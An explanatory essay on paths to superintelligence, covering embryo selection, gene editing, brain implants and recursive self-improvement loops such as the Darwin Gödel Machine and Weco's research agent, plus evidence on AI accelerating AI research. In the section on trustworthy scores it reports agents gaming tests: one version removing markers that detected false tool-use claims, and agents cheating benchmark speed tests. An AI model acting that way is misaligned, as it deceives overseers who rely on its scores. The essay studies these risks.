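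### Repeating the selection in the laboratory

Selection would be far more powerful if it could run for several generations before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom describe how a laboratory might do this. It would pick the highest-scoring embryos from a batch, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm, perhaps within six months. It would then combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. If each round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50 in about five years.

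The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Conception, a start-up with funding from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs, but City News Service's *Super babies?* describes such work as still at an early stage. The procedure would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which might put off many parents. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and thought laboratory-grown eggs and sperm could make very large changes possible.

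The size of the gain is hard to predict. Within the existing human range, Lin and colleagues found that each step up in the score went with about the same increase in ability at the top as in the middle. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports the same pattern. People three standard deviations above average on the score were, on average, one to two standard deviations above average in their adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Ten rounds of selection could produce scores that no human has ever had, and there is no data on what such people would be like.

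There are several reasons to expect the simple pattern to break down. Many variants in a genetic score are only markers that lie close to the variants that affect the brain. DNA is reshuffled in every generation, so after several rounds the markers may no longer be inherited together with those variants. The effects of variants that each help a little might also stop adding up once somebody has nearly all of them, or the combination might harm that person's health. Gusev points to another problem in data from British volunteers. Variants associated with higher test scores in the people who carry them tend to be associated with lower scores in people whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. Nobody has a convincing explanation, so geneticists may not fully understand what the genetic scores measure.

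Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, so selection can push a trait well outside its original range. But these chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Breeders could see these problems as they appeared and adjust, while selection in a laboratory would skip the generations in which problems show up.

### Editing genes

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors carry, whereas editing could in principle give an embryo any variant. De Araujo compares the two methods in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins after he had edited a gene involved in HIV infection. Nobody has reported editing an embryo to raise a child's intelligence.

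The main obstacle to raising intelligence by gene editing is that intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which shift IQ by a small fraction of a point. If each successful edit added a fifth of a point, matching a 5-point gain from embryo selection would take 25 edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference and which are only markers, since editing a marker has no benefit. Embryo selection doesn't require this knowledge, because a polygenic score can use markers to predict intelligence. Each additional edit also adds a risk of damage, since CRISPR, the usual editing tool, sometimes cuts in the wrong place or deletes large stretches of DNA. Targeting rare variants with large effects would take fewer edits, but most of the known ones lower intelligence, so correcting them would bring a person closer to average.

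### Connecting a brain to a computer

Implants could help people who are already adults, and might also let them communicate faster. *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) points out that computers communicate in gigabits per second and people in bits per second. As a result, much of what a person works out never leaves their head.

Bostrom nevertheless doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and electrodes can move. A paralysed patient may accept those risks, but a healthy person has much less reason to. Most of the benefits are also available without surgery. Anyone can look up a fact on a screen, and the eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. The brain is slower at making sense of what arrives, and a faster connection wouldn't help with that. Engineers also can't copy knowledge into a brain like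 a file, because each brain stores concepts in its own pattern of connections.

Today's best implants do the opposite and get information out of the brain. Casey Harrell, an American with the nerve disease ALS, has electrodes that record the signals his brain produces when he tries to speak, and software turns those signals into words. He has communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at about 56 words per minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). Other systems have reached 62 and 78 words per minute, while ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes an implant that let one paralysed man type 110 characters, or about 22 words, per minute, with errors in 1.6% of words.

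The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter. On that basis, Harrell's implant transmits about 6 bits per second and the typing implant about 2, compared with about 15 for ordinary speech. Newer hardware may raise these figures. The company Paradromics has begun a trial of a wireless speech implant with more than 400 electrodes, and News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes its first user. All of these devices greatly help patients by restoring an ability that most people have, but they don't exceed human performance.

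A future implant might connect its user to a powerful AI system, and together they might do things that no unaided person could. To find out what the implant contributed, a judge could test the AI alone, and then test the same person using it through a keyboard. If the keyboard worked nearly as well as the implant, the superhuman ability would come from the AI.

### How one would recognise an enhanced person

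IQ tests, the obvious way to measure raised intelligence, stop working at the superhuman levels where they would be needed. An IQ score expresses a person's rank in a population on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Test makers set this scale by giving the test to a sample of perhaps two thousand people. About one person in 740 scores above 145, so the sample contains two or three of them. Only one in 32,000 should score above 160, so the sample probably contains nobody that able and the makers have to extrapolate. An IQ of 190 would correspond to about one person in a billion, and 200 to one in 77 billion, more than nine times the number of people alive.

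A claim that somebody has an IQ of 200 has no clear meaning. The score would rank them above 77 billion people, which is more than there are to compare them with. Unlike height, IQ has no fixed unit, so the score wouldn't show how much better they are at thinking either. A judge would learn more by giving them problems that the best specialists had failed to solve.

Whether the enhancement caused the ability is a separate question. A brilliant child from a selected embryo is weak evidence that selection worked, because people who can pay $50,000 to $200,000 for the service can also pay for good schools, and some of their children would have been brilliant anyway. A fair test would randomly assign willing parents to receive either their highest-scoring embryo or a random one. Reliably detecting a 5-point IQ gain would take about 140 children in each group, and a 2.5-point gain about 560. City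 News Service reports an estimate of hundreds of screened children worldwide in 2025, the oldest just over five, and their parents selected for many different traits.

Observers would have plenty of time to judge whether an enhanced person was unusually intelligent. A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Iterated selection would speed up the generations in the laboratory, but the last embryos would still have to grow up. Early results could mislead, since the scores predict intelligence less well in childhood than in adulthood. Even so, there would be about two decades of school results and repeated tests to examine before an enhanced person began a career in research, whereas a new AI model can go from training to widespread use within months.

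## AI systems that design better AI systems

A child born from a selected embryo takes two decades to grow up, whereas an AI system can test a change to its own program within hours. If AI systems could design better AI systems, the cycle might repeat many times within those two decades. As of December 2026, several research groups have built such loops, but each loop improves only part of an AI system, and people still choose the goals and write the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

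### Good's argument

The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that people would build the first such machine, probably out of artificial neural circuitry, and that machines would design all the later ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
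2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought somebody would probably build it before 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in *Technological Singularity*.

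The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support. A machine that is better than people at design could design anything they can, including itself. Whether it could design something better than itself depends on how hard the next improvement is. Even an endless series of improvements needn't produce an explosion. If the first adds 10% to the machine's original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20%. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they arrive.

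### How the loop works

The loop starts when an AI system examines its own record, including the tasks it has failed, and proposes a change to itself. It writes the code for that change, and an automatic test compares the new version with the old one. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one and proposes the next change.

Suppose a coding agent (a language model with tools for writing and running programs) often makes mistakes because it rewrites a whole file to change one line. It gives itself a tool for editing single lines. The new version solves more test problems and also makes fewer mistakes when it next edits its own code. The process is recursive because of this second benefit: the improved agent is better at improving itself. If the original agent proposed every change, the process would be an ordinary search for better programs.

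The easiest part of an AI system to change is the program around the model, known as the harness, which supplies instructions, tools and memory. Changing the training procedure could bring larger gains, but to test a change researchers must train at least a small model. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

A model can also edit its own weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news site, describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights did this and improved for eight rounds in a row. It gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, while smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Improving chips takes longest, because a factory has to make each new design before AI can run on it. According to Huxiu, OpenAI reports that AI has improved its chip designs by up to about 14% on a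 combined measure of power use, performance and area.

### Proof, testing and evolution

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and the goal, which is usually to collect as much reward as possible over the machine's lifetime.

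The searcher generates candidate replacements for the program and tries to prove, for each one, that switching to it now would bring more expected reward than keeping the current program. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the switch, which can replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

To meet this condition, a candidate has to be better than keeping the present program, which could search further and find a better replacement later. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best available, given its axioms and its original search method.

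The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, proofs are unavailable long before that limit matters, since nobody can write axioms that settle whether a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs. Engineers improve systems without proofs all the time by trying things out. This weakens Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about the drawback, which was that people can't do much either when no proof exists.

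*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced proof with testing. The system began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The language model stayed the same throughout. In each round, the system selected a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempted ten programming tasks and, if it could still edit code, went on to harder tests. Every working agent entered the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

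The system favoured parents with high scores and few offspring, but gave every agent in the archive some chance of being chosen. This mattered because the best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that did worse than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing specific text instead of the whole file. They had also begun to try a task several times and pick the best attempt. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched both the original agent and the best agent to a newer model,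 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent then solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent solved 59.5%.

In a comparison run, the original agent made every modification, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. People still wrote the tests and the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants.

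Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve algorithms, including some that Google uses to train Gemini, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each candidate version. AlphaEvolve gives some earlier candidates to the Gemini models, which suggest edits. A fast model suggests many, and a stronger one suggests fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve stores the highest-scoring programs in a database and uses them as starting points for further edits.

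Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. These figures imply that even an instant version of the calculation would have cut training time by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve doesn't edit itself, but it benefits when Google trains a better Gemini. Google estimated that this cycle takes months.

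### The strongest results of 2026

In September 2026 the start-up Weco AI applied the same approach to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a new version only if it does better on data the research agent never sees.

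Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's product, which people had spent two years developing. In two further runs, two and four rewrites passed. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat Weco's product on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. Since the budget was fixed, these gains came from better methods rather than a larger budget. The final agent switched between five strategies when it got stuck. It also gave its language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

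Weco's human-built product, not the improved agents, made all 99 proposals in the main run, so the run was not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested whether an improved agent was better at making improvements. They put one in charge of the outer loop for three runs and the human-built agent in charge for three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, but results varied too much between runs to show which agent was better. This result is more directly relevant to Good's argument than the seven rewrites are, because his fourth step requires better machines to be better at designing machines.

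Other groups have made the loop faster. ELITE, a system from November 2026, combines the useful parts of several candidate agents instead of running every candidate on the test tasks. Huxiu reports that it raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took nearly nine times as long.

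### Why the score has to be trustworthy

A loop that tries hundreds of changes is likely to find any gap between what a test measures and what people want. A change that exploits the gap raises the score just as a real improvement would, so the loop keeps it and builds on it. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from claiming that it had used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

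Srikanth and colleagues measured this problem on 38 cases in which an agent had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The original agent cheated the test in 55% of them, producing code that did well on an isolated speed test without a matching gain in real training. The final agent did so in 32% and Weco's product in 39%. Reducing cheating wasn't one of the loop's assigned goals, and it isn't clear which rewrites reduced it. One rewrite also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that an agent's code could affect how the agent was scored, and a harmful rewrite might have done the same.

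Hidden data and repeated tests help, but they cost money. In one study described by Huxiu, checking the changes accounted for 75–94% of the cost of self-improvement. These loops therefore work best on tasks such as making a program faster, where a computer can measure the result within minutes. No quick test can show whether a line of research will be important in ten years.

### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

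Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work.

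Now suppose that AI does the research and that R rises in proportion to A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Substituting A for R and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is greater, progress continues but keeps slowing. With λ−β = 0.2, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. With λ−β = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

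| λ−β | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months | A becomes infinite after about 93 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 120 months | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 242 months | Growth slows but never stops |

The 93 months are the sum of an endless series of shrinking intervals, 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 and so on, which equals 12 / (1 − 0.87) when the ratio 0.87 is left unrounded. No real software becomes infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop applying before then. Ten doublings amount to a thousandfold improvement. Even the slowing case reaches that in about twenty years, so AI could change enormously without an explosion.

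To estimate which case applies, Cunningham and colleagues compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that λ and β are about equal. Progress would then accelerate by itself only if research effort rose faster than A. They calculate that this requires research productivity to rise by more than 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. Since early 2025, productivity has risen by about 9% per point, even using Anthropic engineers' probably inflated estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

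By this calculation the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the present 9% would exceed.

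### Limits on computing and experiments

The model so far assumes that better software is enough to increase research effort. But AI researchers, human or artificial, also need computers for experiments. According to one estimate, only 10% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that λ−β is 0.2 and progress accelerates. Now let research effort depend equally on AI labour and on computing for experiments:

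R = (AI labour)^0.5 × (computing)^0.5

If AI labour rises in proportion to A while computing stays fixed, R rises only as A^0.5. The exponent in the growth rate becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. If thought can't replace experiments at all, extra AI labour soon stops raising R, the exponent falls to −0.8, and each doubling takes 1.74 times as long as the one before. The same software loop can therefore speed up or slow down, depending on how well better planning makes up for a shortage of experiments.

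Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their model implied that it largely can, and the other implied that it can't. Companies could also use the money that better AI earns to buy more computing. If computing grew as fast as A, the acceleration would return, but chips, power stations and data centres take much longer to build than software.

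AI systems that improve AI systems may also run out of easy improvements. Suppose a training run has two stages that take equal time, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that stage took no time, the run would be only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining parts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard that pick the fruit they can reach.

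Progress might also speed up only on tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as programming and parts of mathematics. AI could then become superhuman at making software more efficient while its ability to run a company or plan a scientific career improved at the old pace.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any acceleration would last long enough to matter. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and so bring about a complete break in human history. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

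Thorstad argues that the claim that AI will keep improving itself at an accelerating rate needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. He cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Defenders could give up the claim of sustained acceleration and argue that even a few years of it could take AI from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them, which would still be important.

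Thorstad also points out that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling until 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, whose productivity had fallen eighteenfold since 1971. He thinks using AIs as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem. But the growth model already includes this effect as β. Research effort on chips grew fast enough to offset it, and an AI loop might generate that growth in effort itself. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't show that progress will slow.

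His next objection is that bottlenecks limit the overall speedup. If nine-tenths of an algorithm became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole algorithm would run only ten times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time illustrates this limit. Researchers can then work on whichever part is now slowest, but each switch takes time, and some parts may be impossible to speed up.

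Physical limits are a further obstacle. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Thorstad suggests that algorithms may also be close to the best possible. Later evidence is against this claim about algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. There must be a limit, but nobody knows how far away it is.

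Finally, Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The choice of scale doesn't affect the growth model, because its outcome depends on how much more research a better system does.

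Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the positive arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He similarly argues that Bostrom's examples of easy improvements to AI show only that progress might be fast at first.

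The same complaint applies to the loops of 2025 and 2026, which started from simple agents and ran for days or weeks. They don't support the claim that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's objections leave open the more modest claim that AI might speed up its own progress for several years. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a serious problem for research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge.

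### Could one project leave everyone else behind?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about whether a small project could improve its own AI so fast that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its best tools secret, uses them to make better ones, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a sensible investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

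Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart's work offered a fair historical test. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also expected competitors to stay fairly close together as long as information leaks between them and they share technical standards.

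Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. The team's tools made some tasks easier, but the brains that designed those tools stayed the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would also improve the designer. He thought this difference explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't.

Most of the loops built so far resemble Engelbart's more than Yudkowsky's. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Weco's system improved a language model's tools and workflows but left the model itself unchanged. Experiments in which a model edits its own weights come closer to Yudkowsky's case, but their gains are still small.

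AI might also weaken Hanson's argument about small insights, because one company could create its own large research community by running thousands of copies of a good agent. Those copies would need computing power to test their ideas, so a company with the best agents but few chips might gain little from them. Hanson's point about leaks has held up well so far. Zhang and colleagues published the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and by the end of 2026 at least two other groups had reported systems that rivalled or beat it.

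## Judging whether AI is speeding up its own development

Weco's loop improved a research agent in eight days, but AI companies need months to build a new model. They use their existing models throughout that work, so AI may already be shortening it. Every estimate of this effect is indirect, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have worked without AI.

Some indicators measure how much work AI does, such as its share of a company's code or research tasks. Staff surveys and controlled trials measure how much AI helps the people who use it. Benchmark scores and training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors) track how fast the finished models improve.

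### How much of the work AI does

The simplest indicator is the share of code that AI writes, which is about 80% at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This shows that engineers use AI heavily, but not how much time they save. Writing code is only part of their job, and people still have to review the code AI writes, a step that has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

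AI's code can also be worse than its test results suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of several software projects to judge code changes by recent AI agents. All the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. To see why, suppose that code and other work, such as choosing experiments, matter equally, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A standard economic model would then be

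research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

Suppose instead that every result needs a fixed amount of both, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even instant coding could then only double the output, and researchers would need only twice as much code. If they wrote eight times as much, most of the extra code would contribute nothing. Kwa's argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post said that being able to produce code more easily let their company test more product ideas, but the company found good ones about as often as before.

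In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role in them. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

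By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The increase may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because a small improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

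A more basic problem is that AI changes what work people choose to do, as a reader pointed out on Redwood Research's blog. Suppose a team runs ten important experiments a year, and AI then makes it easy to add ninety minor ones. AI's share of the work would rise greatly even if the ten important ones took as long as before.

### Asking and testing the people who use AI

Surveys can cover parts of the job that don't show up in the code. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is working three times as fast, but may have needed only one. METR also saw reasons to suspect that the answers were too high.

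That month METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a much smaller survey. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 people in a random sample answer "no", up to about 17% of all staff might answer "yes", at the 95% confidence level. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence supported that conclusion.

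By October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People had put little thought into their answers, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In the spring, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated from outside the companies that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

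A controlled trial can measure how much AI speeds up developers without relying on their impressions. Researchers randomly choose which tasks a developer may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. But these trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful. In February 2026 METR reported that more developers were refusing to take part, even for $50 an hour, because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and probably underestimated the speedup.

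### What AI can do without help

Another approach is to give AI a research problem and see how far it gets alone. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% had taken them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

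The models did best relative to people when budgets were small. METR calculated the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement, and for the six models it ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above that budget, spending on people produced more improvement. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. Newer models might do better, and the volunteers' record was already so good that few easy improvements remained.

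Most research lacks the clear goal and exact score of a speedrun. In "shadow evaluations", AI attempts the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judge the result. The authors rejected the AI's attempts. Authors know the problem better than almost anyone and can spot a plausible answer that misses the point, though they may be biased towards their own approach.

AI has done better at the smaller task of choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. A model that makes good individual decisions can still fail at a whole project, because a project requires a long series of decisions and one bad choice near the start can spoil the rest.

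### How fast the models are improving

The most thorough study of a whole company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on unreleased models, training efficiency, computing, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the assessment at length, notes that METR's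 team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made development about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2), somewhat less than the headline figure suggests. Most of this help came from AI assisting human researchers.

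METR listed several ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He accepted METR's broad picture but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating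 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models.

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a Google DeepMind report that found no significant speed-up at the company, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits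 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He meant AI that helps people to build its successors.

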